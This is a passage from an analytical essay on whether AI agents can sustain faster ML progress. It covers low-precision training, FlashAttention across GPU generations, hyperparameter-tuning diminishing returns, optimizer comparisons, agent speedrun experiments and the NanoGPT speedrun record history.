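The loss gap may also cancel some of the gain. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula in 2022 that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. By that formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens needs roughly 50% more text to lower its loss by 1%. Closing a 1% gap would take more compute than a 1.4-fold speed-up saves. The real penalty is probably smaller, because most benchmark scores hardly moved and because Nvidia's researchers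 could narrow the gap by switching to BF16 for the last part of training.

### How many halvings remain

A number needs at least one bit, so a developer who already trains in 4 bits has two halvings left, to 2 bits and then to 1. Together they would raise peak speed by a factor of 4 if each one doubled it. Real runs would speed up by a factor of only about 2 if each halving gave a 1.4-fold gain, which is the most the last halving achieved.

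The scale factors reduce the possible savings further. One 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers adds half a bit per number, so going from 4 bits to 2 and then 1 would actually mean going from 4.5 bits to 2.5 and then 1.5, which cuts the data threefold instead of fourfold. A 2-bit number has only four possible values, and training already fails in 4 bits unless some layers stay in higher precision. The Rubin datasheet lists no format below 4 bits.

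Chip designers can still give more of a chip's area to its shortest format, as they did with the GB300, but the chip's total area limits how far this can go. Dettmers is right that number formats are one-off features. Fu expects an order-of-magnitude gain from 4-bit training and closer co-design. Most of that would have to come from co-design, since the format itself has delivered a factor of 1.4 at most.

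### New chips reopen the gap

The history of FlashAttention, a kernel that fuses the steps of a Transformer's attention calculation, shows what happens when the chip changes. Tri Dao and colleagues published the first version in 2022. The A100 figures come from Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, the H100 figures from Shah and colleagues, and the B200 figures from Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*. All are for 16-bit arithmetic.

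| Version | Chip | Peak (trillion FLOPs per second) | Best share of peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlashAttention | A100 | 312 | 50% |
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 312 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 989 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 989 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-3 | B200 | 2,250 | does not run |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 2,250 | 71% |

Code written for an older chip uses a smaller share of a new chip's speed because chipmakers don't speed up every part equally. Attention multiplies matrices to score how relevant each earlier word is, turns the scores into weights with exponentials, and multiplies again. A separate unit on the chip calculates the exponentials. Zadouri and colleagues calculated that for a typical block of data on the B200, the multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 clock cycles. The H100 multiplies at half the rate per cycle, so the multiplications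 take 2,048 cycles while the exponentials still take 1,024. Code for the H100 could therefore do the exponentials during the multiplications with 1,024 cycles to spare, but the B200 leaves no spare cycles.

Zadouri and colleagues got around this by computing 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial approximation on the chip's general arithmetic units. Nvidia has since doubled the speed of the exponential unit on the B300, so the workaround matters less there. The same bottleneck limits the speedup from low precision. *Attn-QAT*, a 2026 paper on 4-bit attention, explains that the B200's fourfold advantage in 4-bit multiplication mostly disappears in attention because the exponentials take as long as before.

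Once engineers have adapted a kernel to a chip, the next gains are small again. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, September 2026) describes a kernel that beat FlashAttention-4 on the B200 by an average of 7.3%, though it was 1.5% slower in one of the four groups of tests.

So the gain does recur, but it doesn't accumulate. A kernel's speed is

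speed = peak throughput × share of peak

Between FlashAttention-2 on the A100 and FlashAttention-4 on the B200, the best speed rose from about 228 to 1,613 trillion FLOPs per second, a factor of 7.1. The chips' peak speed rose by a factor of 7.2, so the share of peak fell slightly. Each new chip lowered the share of peak that the existing kernel reached, and each rewrite recovered that loss, so the growth came from the chips. Over any number of chip generations, software can contribute no more than the initial gap between the kernel's speed and the peak, which is a factor of 2 for a kernel that starts at 50% of peak.

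Developers still had to rewrite software to take advantage of the H100's higher peak speed. FlashAttention-2 ran only about 1.5 times as fast on the H100 as on the A100, although the peak had more than tripled. If its speed had risen in proportion to the peak, it would have run about twice as fast as it did.

Chips improve more slowly than kernels. An agent can write and benchmark many new kernels a day, but a change to a chip's design has to go through manufacturing before anyone can train on it. AI can help with the design, as Google DeepMind reports AlphaEvolve has done, but that doesn't remove the wait for manufacturing.

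The next gap may be smaller, because Nvidia promises that code optimized for its Blackwell chips (including the GB200 and GB300) will carry over to Rubin without trouble. But *Vera Rubin NVL72*, a January 2026 analysis, estimates that most unmodified workloads will run only 1.5 to 2 times as fast on Rubin as on the GB300, even though Rubin's peak 8-bit speed is 3.5 times as high.

### What faster tuning is worth

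Tuning a whole training system to a new chip has taken a long time. In Patel and Nishball's figures, BF16 utilization on the H100 was 34% in January 2024, about a year after the chip's mass deployment began. It reached 54% that December through software improvements alone, such as better fused kernels and communication code. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, gained little between November 2024 and April 2025, which suggests that the easy improvements were running out. Software for running models can improve faster. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports a gain of up to 2.7 times in six months on the same GB300 hardware.

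Agents could shorten this period. Barber describes how OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to remove hidden automatic optimizations from Triton, a language and compiler for writing kernels. Those optimizations helped a wide range of code, but a small edit could change which ones applied and so have an outsized effect on the result. Without them, an agent can more easily tell what its change did.

Consider a chip that starts at 35% utilization and rises steadily to 70%. Measure its output in peak-months, the work it would do in a month at full peak throughput. If tuning takes 12 months, average utilization in the first year is 52.5%:

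12 × 0.525 = 6.3 peak-months

If agents cut the tuning time to 2 months, the chip runs at 70% for the other ten:

2 × 0.525 + 10 × 0.70 = 8.05 peak-months

The faster schedule delivers 28% more useful compute in the first year. Perfect code from the first day would deliver 33% more, so cutting the schedule from 12 months to 2 captures most of the possible gain. With the H100's actual rise from 34% to 54%, the same change in schedule would have delivered 19% more.

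After the first year, both chips run at the same speed and the lead stops growing. Over four years of use, the slow schedule yields 31.5 peak-months and the fast one yields 33.25, which is under 6% more. A company that keeps multiplying its stock of chips gains more from the fast schedule, because most of its compute comes from chips in their first year. Even then, if agents tune every new generation in two months, the advantage stays at no more than 28% from one generation to the next.

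Faster code also can't fix every cause of delay. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that no company had yet completed a large training run on Nvidia's GB200 racks, partly because the software was immature and the copper connections between the GPUs kept failing.

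## Why hyperparameter tuning runs into diminishing returns

Tuning gains are also limited, but by the training method, so the limit would exist on any chip. These gains shrink because of the shape of the loss curve, as stated in the third premise of the case against a lasting acceleration.

### The loss curve is flat near the best setting

Take a single hyperparameter, the learning rate. If it's too low, the model learns slowly. If it's too high, each step overshoots and training becomes unstable. The final loss reaches its minimum somewhere in between, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. Close to that point the curve is approximately quadratic:

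loss = best loss + c × d²

where d is the distance from the best setting and c is a constant. For a learning rate, it makes sense to measure d in doublings. Suppose c is 0.04 and the learning rate is a quarter of its best value, so d = 2. The excess loss, the part that better tuning could remove, is 0.04 × 2² = 0.16. Doubling the learning rate halves the distance and leaves an excess of 0.04, so this one change removes three quarters of it. Halving the distance again removes 0.03, and the next halving removes 0.0075. Each halving gains a quarter as much as the one before.

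Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, tested whether real models behave this way. They trained 1,024 models with randomly chosen settings on each of three tasks: training a small language model, adapting an existing one, and classifying images. Near the best settings, the results closely matched a quadratic function of the settings, plus random noise from the models' starting values and the order of the data. Between 34% and 57% of the random configurations fell inside this region, depending on the task, so a search reaches diminishing returns after its first few trials.

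### What each further gain costs

A real run has several hyperparameters, and nobody knows their best values in advance. The simplest way to look for them is random search, which tries k random combinations and keeps the best. Lourie and colleagues derived how fast this improves. Let g be the effective number of hyperparameters, which leaves out those that barely affect the loss. The settings with an excess loss below e fill a g-dimensional ellipsoid whose width grows with the square root of e. The chance that one random trial lands inside it is therefore

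P = (e / R)^(g/2)

where R is the largest excess loss in the region searched. All k trials miss with probability (1 − P)^k. Setting this to one half gives the typical result of a search, which for more than a few trials is close to

e ≈ R × (0.69 / k)^(2/g)

Halving the excess loss takes 2^(g/2) times as many trials, where g is the number of effective hyperparameters. That is twice as many trials when g is two, four times as many when it is four, and eight times as many when it is six.

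Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) cites estimates that a language model's loss falls as compute increases, with a power-law exponent as small as 0.05. At that exponent, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute.

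The table combines the two formulas for a made-up but plausible case, with four effective hyperparameters, a best possible loss of 3.3 and R = 0.4. The third column shows how much compute the run needs to match a perfectly tuned one.

| Trials | Typical excess loss | Compute relative to perfect tuning | Speed-up from the last fourfold increase in trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.104 | 1.85 | – |
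| 40 | 0.052 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| 160 | 0.026 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 640 | 0.013 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Increasing the number of tuning trials from 10 to 40 speeds up training by 35%. Increasing it from 160 to 640 takes 16 times as many extra trials and speeds up training by 8%. Any number of further trials could add at most another 8%.

Agents can use the results of earlier trials to estimate which hyperparameters minimize the loss, so they can get the same total gain as a random search with far fewer trials. But searching more efficiently doesn't lower the minimum loss, so the gains also run out sooner.

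Finding the last improvements takes a lot of compute with any tuning method because results vary randomly between runs. Averaging n runs reduces this variation only by a factor of √n, so an agent needs four times as many runs to detect a difference half as large. Differences in loss between settings shrink quickly near the minimum, so an agent can end up using most of its compute to check whether an improvement is real.

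### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Running hundreds of trials on a model that takes weeks to train is too expensive. Developers instead tune a small model and use its settings for the large one, but this fails if the best settings change with model size.

The best learning rate changes with a model's width. Each output of a layer is a sum with one term per input. A training step adjusts all the weights in that sum, and because the adjustments come from the same training text, they tend to push the output in the same direction. With twice as many inputs, the same learning rate moves the output about twice as far. A rate that suits a narrow model can therefore make a wide one unstable.

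Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed a correction called muP (maximal update parameterization), which scales the learning rates and starting weights so that each step changes every layer's output by about the same amount at any width. With Adam, the most common family of optimizers, this means dividing the learning rate of the inner layers by the width. If 0.008 is best for a model 256 units wide, the best rate at 4,096 units should be 0.0005 under muP. For the newer optimizer Muon, Qiu and colleagues use a learning rate that depends only on the ratio of a layer's output size to its input size, so it doesn't change when both grow in proportion. They also found that with some newer optimizers, the best learning rate still drifts at realistic widths under muP, though extra normalization of the updates reduces the drift.

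Large models are also less sensitive to their hyperparameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran random searches on models of different sizes. The share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Finding such a configuration therefore takes about 13 random trials on average for the small model and fewer than 4 for the larger one. As the models grew, the effective number of hyperparameters dropped to about one, at which point halving the excess loss takes 1.4 times as many trials. Lourie and colleagues think several transfer methods all work reasonably well because slightly wrong settings do little harm to a large model's performance.

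Both findings mean that agents can gain less by tuning. Tuning matters most on small models, which are the ones agents experiment on, so a gain measured there probably overstates the gain on a large model. A company that already transfers its settings well starts its large runs with nearly optimal settings.

### Optimizer speed-ups against a well-tuned baseline

Poor tuning of a baseline can also make an algorithmic gain look larger than it is. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years, and many papers have claimed that their replacements for it train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that these replacements had been tuned more carefully than AdamW. One common baseline used GPT-3's training recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as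 fast on a model with 100 million parameters, so a new optimizer that merely matched well-tuned AdamW would have looked up to twice as fast as the baseline.

Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on between one and eight times the usual amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter. For models of up to 520 million parameters, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. In the first round, they repeated this until no change helped. After that, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with model size or the amount of text. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best hyperparameter values with a formula fitted to the smaller models. They measured an optimizer's speed-up as the number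 of tokens AdamW needed to reach the same loss, divided by the number the optimizer needed.

No other optimizer tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, adjust each matrix of parameters as a whole instead of number by number, and they were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters they were only 1.1 times as fast and no longer improved benchmark results. When trained on the most text, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% across ten benchmarks and the Muon model 66.98%. Extrapolating the trend, the team predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

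Qiu and colleagues dispute that the advantage shrinks as models grow. They scaled the settings with muP and reduced weight decay, which keeps parameters small, in proportion to width. Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, Shampoo, then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers scaled the settings incorrectly, the advantage quickly disappeared. Wen and colleagues checked their formula at 1.2 billion parameters with a full search, and its settings came within 0.003 of the best loss, but they ran this check on AdamW. If the formula works less well for Muon, their results understate Muon's advantage on the largest models. Muon's use in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 also makes it unlikely that its advantage ends at 7 billion parameters, although nobody outside the company knows how a well-tuned AdamW would have performed on that model.

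Even on the more favourable result, one of the most successful new optimizers of recent years gives a one-time gain of 1.4x. Adopting it also creates new tuning work, because different optimizers need different settings. Wen and colleagues found that the Lion optimizer works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, against 0.1 for AdamW. Like a new chip, a new method reopens a performance gap that agents can close, but the lasting growth comes from the method itself.

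### Ten thousand runs by two agents

One track of the NanoGPT speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time, tests this kind of search directly. Contestants all train the same 124-million-parameter model on the same data to a validation loss of 3.28. They may change only the optimizer, its hyperparameters, the schedules for varying settings during the run, and the model's initial weights. A record can therefore include both tuning gains and algorithmic gains.

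The AI company Prime Intellect let OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, work on this track for two weeks and published the results in May 2026. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the project's archive, the track's reference version of Muon needs 3,500 steps, and the best public record at the start was 3,225. By the end, human contestants had lowered the record to 2,990. Codex reached 2,950, and Claude Code reached 2,930, which is 2% below the human record. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the experiment used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips.

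The agents were good at sweeping hyperparameters and combining known methods, but they depended on people for the methods. When the human record moved ahead of theirs, Prime Intellect started a new session in which the agents built on the latest public submissions. After the restart, Opus found Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon, in a contributor's code and included it in its final recipe. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions while running.

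In a separate session, the agents could test only ideas that passed a novelty check. They wrote many proposals but couldn't get any to beat the baseline.

The agents tended to keep adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. Prime Intellect had them remove components one at a time and, for Opus's final recipe, also let them retune some settings. This saved about 20 steps, because some components were making the result worse. Only about 5% of all runs went into pruning.

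The agents also made the mistakes that Wen and colleagues warn about. They sometimes dropped a new optimizer after testing it without retuning its learning rate. Codex stopped some runs before the final learning rate decay, during which the ranking of two optimizers can reverse. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also to enforce the rules or restart an agent. In the first session, Claude Code was idle for about 22 hours because it kept stopping to ask for directions.

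### Eighteen models without the internet

In August 2026 Prime Intellect followed up with 153 runs by 18 models, described in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access, so it couldn't copy current submissions. It started from a tuned baseline and knew only that something better existed. To set a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. The margin below 3.28 leaves about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. The baseline was listed at 3,250 steps on the public leaderboard but needed 3,290 to pass this test.

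Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, cutting the number of training steps from the baseline's 3,290 to 2,726, a 1.21x speed-up, after 8.7 days and 811 experiments. Prime Intellect puts the human record at 2,600 steps. According to its table of results, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and that record. Opus 5 saved 370 steps, or 53.6% of the gap.

The 2,600-step record is uncertain because it comes from a submission that the speedrun's organizers hadn't yet accepted, and it may not have faced the same test as the agents' recipes. If it also needed 40 more steps to pass, Fable closed 87% of the gap.

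Progress slowed in most of the long runs. The table compares the first day with later days in the best run of each of the five leading models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Saved on the first day | Saved per later day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 165 | 75 |
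| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 110 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 130 | 23 |

Fable saved about as many steps on its first day as in the following week. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3.8 Max, which saved 65 steps on its first day and 105 on its second. The ranking of models is also uncertain, because two runs of the same model with the same tools typically ended their first day 54 steps apart, which is more than Fable's lead over Opus 5 at that point. Fable's much larger final lead comes partly from running three times as long.

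Almost all the models found the same successful ideas, and they differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models abandoned a family of methods after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful normalization step because of its own bugs. Stronger models reran experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas when the recipe changed. In 42 of the runs, the agent worked out that comparing two recipes is much less noisy when both are trained from the same seed, which let it detect smaller gains without extra compute.

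When Fable couldn't find any more single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were each harmful alone. Under the quadratic, two such changes can help when made together. Suppose the excess loss is u² + v² − 1.8uv, where u and v are the distances of two settings from their best values, and both are now 1. The excess is then 0.2. Correcting either setting alone raises it to 1, but correcting both lowers it to 0. An agent that makes only single changes of this size gets stuck at 0.2. Searches that vary one hyperparameter at a time, including the one by Wen and colleagues, can miss such improvements.

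### Whether the agents ran out of room or ideas

If the 2,600-step submission holds up, the task still allowed further gains when the agents stopped improving. The agents in the May study finished 330 steps above that level, and Fable finished 126 above it. Fable beat the May result by 204 steps without internet access or a fundamentally new method. Evidently, known techniques could have given the earlier agents much larger gains, and those agents fell short at least partly because they lacked skill in running experiments.

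None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. The agents did have a good technical grasp of those methods. For example, Muon makes each update roughly equal in strength in every direction. Kimi K3 built a small simulation and found coefficients that made the strengths almost exactly equal, but dropped the idea when the loss was slightly higher in a real training run. Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty and says it can't tell whether the speedrun setup or the models' abilities are responsible.

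The setup does work against new ideas. A new optimizer starts with untuned settings and competes against a recipe that hundreds of experiments have refined. Wen and colleagues found that doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value erased its advantage over a weaker optimizer. An agent told to keep beating the current best has little reason to spend fifty runs tuning something that looks worse at first. Insufficient tuning could also explain some of the failures in the novelty session, where agents didn't always retune the learning rate. Amazon's kernel search got past a similar problem by continuing to develop designs that started out slower. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with optimizers, giving each new one as much tuning as the baseline before the agent compares them.

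The rules also exclude many ideas because they fix the model and data. The speedrun's wall-clock track lets contestants change the model too, and there Brunborg (2026) used one new idea, described in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, to cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds.

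## What the NanoGPT speedrun records show

Contestants on the speedrun's wall-clock track can change the model, optimizer, settings and kernels, so the records mix throughput, tuning and algorithmic gains. Each record comes with its code and a time on the same hardware, which makes the track good for checking whether efficiency gains shrink as they accumulate, and what kind of gains they are.

### The rules and the record history

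Contestants race to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, using eight H100 GPUs. The contest started from Karpathy's 2024 replication of the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. His code took 45 minutes to reach the target.

Loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a p of 3.8%, or about one chance in 27. *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, defines the target exactly: the model must give the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text a combined probability of at least

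e^(−3.28 × 10,485,760)

Any valid way of assigning probabilities to text qualifies, which turned out to matter for the latest records.

An older version of the rules forbids contestants from changing the stream of training or validation tokens. Contestants must also repeat their training run enough times to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target, unless they have only made the same run execute faster. After the 21st record, the organizers banned extra compiler settings that saved a few seconds but could make compilation take more than half an hour. They also changed how they timed runs. According to Brunborg's list of records, the new timing and a newer version of PyTorch together raised the standing record from 176 to 180.8 seconds.

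| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | 176 seconds | 15 |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31 |
| September 2026 | 67.6 seconds | 40 |
| September 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds (Brunborg's report) | 403 |

The record time fell unevenly. After January 2025 it stayed near three minutes until July, and some people thought the contest was saturated. It then fell by 20% within three months (*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*).

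### How large the steps were

Small gains multiply, so the useful measure of a record is the percentage by which it cut the time. If n records take the time from a to b, the average cut is

1 − (b/a)^(1/n)

Over 70 records, the training time fell from 180.8 to 67.56 seconds, an average cut of 1.4% per record (1 − (67.56/180.8)^(1/70)). The table splits those 70 records in half and compares them with the previous 20.

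| Records | Time in seconds | Average cut | Median cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 20 improvements | 2,700 to 176 | 12.8% | – |
| Next 35 | 180.8 to 113.6 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Next 35 | 113.6 to 67.56 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The steps shrank by a factor of about nine after the first 20 records and then stopped shrinking. The median drifted down very slightly, but a few larger steps kept the average up. Six of the last 35 records cut the time by 3% or more, compared with one of the 35 before them. The largest cut, 8.1%, came from moving much more of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers and shortening the vectors that the attention mechanism compares. That record doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the averages are 1.25% and 1.27% without the largest step in each group of 35.

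The time saved fell from 67 seconds over the earlier 35 records to 46 seconds over the later 35. But compounding depends on percentage gains, and seventy steps of 1.4% multiplied to a 2.7-fold speed-up.

This looks different from tuning a fixed method, where each further gain takes several times as many trials as the last. Speedrun contestants kept changing the method, and each change brought new settings to tune and new kernels to write. But the size of each record's gain is an imperfect measure of how hard progress has become, because contributors decide how many changes to bundle into one record, and the record list omits the hours and failed attempts behind each one.

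### Where the ideas came from

METR used Claude Code to review the code changes behind the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026. It graded each idea's depth as shallow, moderate, deep or breakthrough. It also noted whether the contributor had imported the idea directly from a paper or library, adapted it with significant changes, or invented it for the speedrun.

Shallow and moderate ideas together account for about 21x of the 31x speed-up. Because speed-ups multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Batch-size schedules are an example of a moderate idea, and Muon is METR's example of a breakthrough. One of the most valuable records, the 12th, gained 30% almost entirely by adopting FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that had just come out.

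Imported ideas sped up training 6.7x, adapted ideas 3.0x and invented ones 1.6x. Most of the first 20 records imported techniques that researchers already knew, such as rotary embeddings (which encode each word's position in the text), and Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the later records were inventions.

Part of the early 15x speedup therefore came from catching up on published research. Karpathy's starting code reproduced a 2019 model, and researchers had published five years of improvements since then. Contestants used up most of those improvements in eight months. The drop in the gain per record from 13% to 1.4% marks the end of this catching up, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the rate at which new ideas were running out.

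Most of the inventions that followed gave small speedups. According to *modded-nanogpt*, Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26. The roughly 19 later inventions in METR's dataset together account for the remaining speedup of about 1.3x. They averaged a little over 1% each, about the same as the other records of the time.

Such accounting probably undervalues deep ideas. It counts only the time Muon saved when it was introduced. But eight of the records since January 2025 mention Muon in their descriptions, and they speed it up, change which matrices it treats together, or retune it. METR's categories would count many of these follow-ups as shallow or moderate, but they couldn't have existed without the original. The 21x therefore doesn't imply that agents limited to shallow changes could have achieved it by themselves.

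### Less arithmetic or faster arithmetic

The speedrun can also test how much the hardware limit matters, because that limit applies to throughput gains but not to savings in FLOPs.

According to the repository, Karpathy's code needed 10 billion training tokens and the three-minute record needed 0.73 billion, 13.7 times fewer. Training time fell by a factor of 15. If the arithmetic per token stayed about the same, faster execution contributed only a factor of about 1.1 (15/13.7).

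Utilization can be estimated from the same figures. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, excluding attention, the 45-minute run needed about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and the three-minute run about 5.4 × 10¹⁷. Eight H100s can do 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second in BF16, so utilization was about 35% in the 45-minute run and 38% in the three-minute run.

Estimates of the FLOPs used for each record show the same pattern over the whole contest up to early 2026. Training FLOPs fell by almost the same factor as training time, and everything else added a speedup of about 1.1x. AI models made these estimates from the record logs, so the second digit is unreliable, but FLOP savings clearly accounted for much more of the speedup than everything else. METR cites two analyses, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, that compare the speedrun with the original GPT-2. Both find that the FLOPs needed at this scale have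 fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019.

Of the 56 records between May 2025 and March 2026, about 20 have descriptions that mention only faster execution, through fused kernels, better communication between GPUs, or new versions of PyTorch. Multiplied together, those 20 give a combined speedup of about 1.2x. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough savings for changes made in 2025, which total 9 seconds for engineering changes and 19 seconds for changes to the machine-learning method. Throughput work seems to have supplied between a quarter and a third of the progress in this period, far more than its net contribution over the whole contest.

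The likely explanation is that much of the kernel work restored throughput that new methods had reduced. Suppose a new method halves the FLOPs but adds several small memory-bound operations, so the run takes 60% of its old time instead of 50%. Throughput falls to 0.5/0.6, or 83% of what it was. An engineer then writes a fused kernel that makes the run 1.2 times as fast. Time and FLOPs are now both 50% of the original, so throughput is back to its original level, even though the kernel cut the run time by a sixth. FlashAttention's history follows a similar pattern, except that the kernel work made up for losses from new chips rather than new methods.

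There was also less to gain than a few years earlier, because Karpathy's code already used fused kernels, FlashAttention and PyTorch's compiler. Training the largest GPT-2 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy replicated it in 2024 for $672. Computing had become about 10 times cheaper, and the replication used about a third of the FLOPs. Better use of the chips had therefore already contributed the remaining factor of roughly 2 to 2.5, though the inputs are uncertain enough that the true figure could be close to 1 or several times larger.

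Both Byrnes and Chi et al. are right that throughput gains are bounded, but the bound had little effect on how fast the speedrun advanced. Even perfect utilization would have made the 45-minute run less than three times as fast in BF16.

### From 67.6 to 39.9 seconds

In September 2026 a single record cut the training time by 41%. At the earlier average of 1.4% per record, a cut that large would have taken about 37 records. The September record combined several changes, and Brunborg's list gives only their joint effect.

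Some of the changes reduce the arithmetic. A language model normally computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2's case, each time it makes a prediction. The output layer that computes these scores holds nearly a third of the parameters in the original 124-million-parameter model. Early in training, the new record used sampled softmax, which scores the correct token against a sample of the others instead of all of them. The model also had fewer layers, and some of its attention layers compared shorter vectors.

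Other changes increased throughput. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps, now ran entirely in 8 bits. The code also captured the whole training step as a CUDA graph, which lets the GPU software record the sequence of kernels once and replay it. This avoids the delay of launching each kernel separately, which matters more as training steps get shorter. The last change was a new group of optimizers called ANVIL.

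The most unusual component was a hashed n-gram table with 84.6 million rows. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. The idea has a precursor in the 62nd record, Bigram Hash Embedding, which cut the time by 5.3%. It works like this:

1. For each position in the text, the code takes the current token and the one before it.
2. A hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles its input, turns the pair into a row number.
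3. The model reads the vector of numbers stored in that row and adds it to its internal representation of the text at each layer.
4. Training adjusts the vector, so it comes to hold whatever is useful to know after that pair.

A bigger table with longer sequences can hold more specific information. Two sequences sometimes share a row, but this happens less often as the table grows. Reading a row takes almost no arithmetic however many rows there are, so the model can store far more numbers without using more FLOPs per token. The contest limits the parameters the model uses for each token to about 124 million, and a table's rows count toward that limit only when the model reads them.

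This kind of memory has uses outside the contest. METR traces Bigram Hash Embedding partly to Engram, DeepSeek's design for adding n-gram lookup tables to large language models. DeepSeek found that a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram beat a comparable model without it at the same training compute.

### From 39.9 to 6.7 seconds

Brunborg's record went further in the same direction, with a table that needs no training. A GPU server also contains ordinary processors (CPUs), which were mostly idle in earlier records. Brunborg used them to build the table, which he calls a hint corpus. It lists the tokens that follow each n-gram in 37 billion tokens of text, about 50 times as much text as the three-minute record trained on. Counting which tokens follow each n-gram takes far less computation than training on the same text.

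At each position, the code looks up the preceding tokens and gives the model the most common continuations as hints. During training, the model learns how much weight to give them. Hints from long matches are rare but reliable. For example, the validation text includes a passage from *The Merchant of Venice*, and the only likely next word after "If you prick us, do we not" is "bleed".

Language models are bad at learning text that they have seen only a few times, and the table helps most with such text. Brunborg looked at validation passages that occur between one and five times in the hint corpus, including parts of *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation. The model probably never saw these passages in training. Hints reduced the loss on them from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19, which raised the typical probability of the right token from 1–3% to 83–97%. Most of the gain, however,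 came from stock phrases and ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements, and only a small part came from famous quotations.

Good hints on a modest number of tokens can save a lot of training, because the target is an average loss. Suppose one token in ten gets a hint that lowers its loss from 2.5 to 0.3. The average loss falls by 0.22, enough to take a model from 3.50 to 3.28. Loss falls so slowly with added compute that reaching 3.50 takes perhaps a quarter to a third of the compute needed to reach 3.28 without hints. The actual record was six times as fast as the one before it, a gain equivalent to about 127 average records.

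Faster kernels alone could not have produced a 6.7-second time. The three-minute run used 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which would take eight H100s 69 seconds at peak BF16 throughput or 34 seconds at peak 8-bit throughput. A 6.7-second run must therefore do at most a fifth as much arithmetic.

### Whether the n-gram gains are general

The hints suit this contest unusually well. FineWeb's validation text comes from the same collection of web pages as its training text, and web pages repeat each other. Copying a repeated phrase lowers the loss as effectively as understanding a new one. The hardware is also fixed, so the CPUs cost nothing extra. It is debatable whether the method respects the spirit of the older rule about training tokens, because Brunborg doesn't change the training stream but the table adds information from a great deal of other text.

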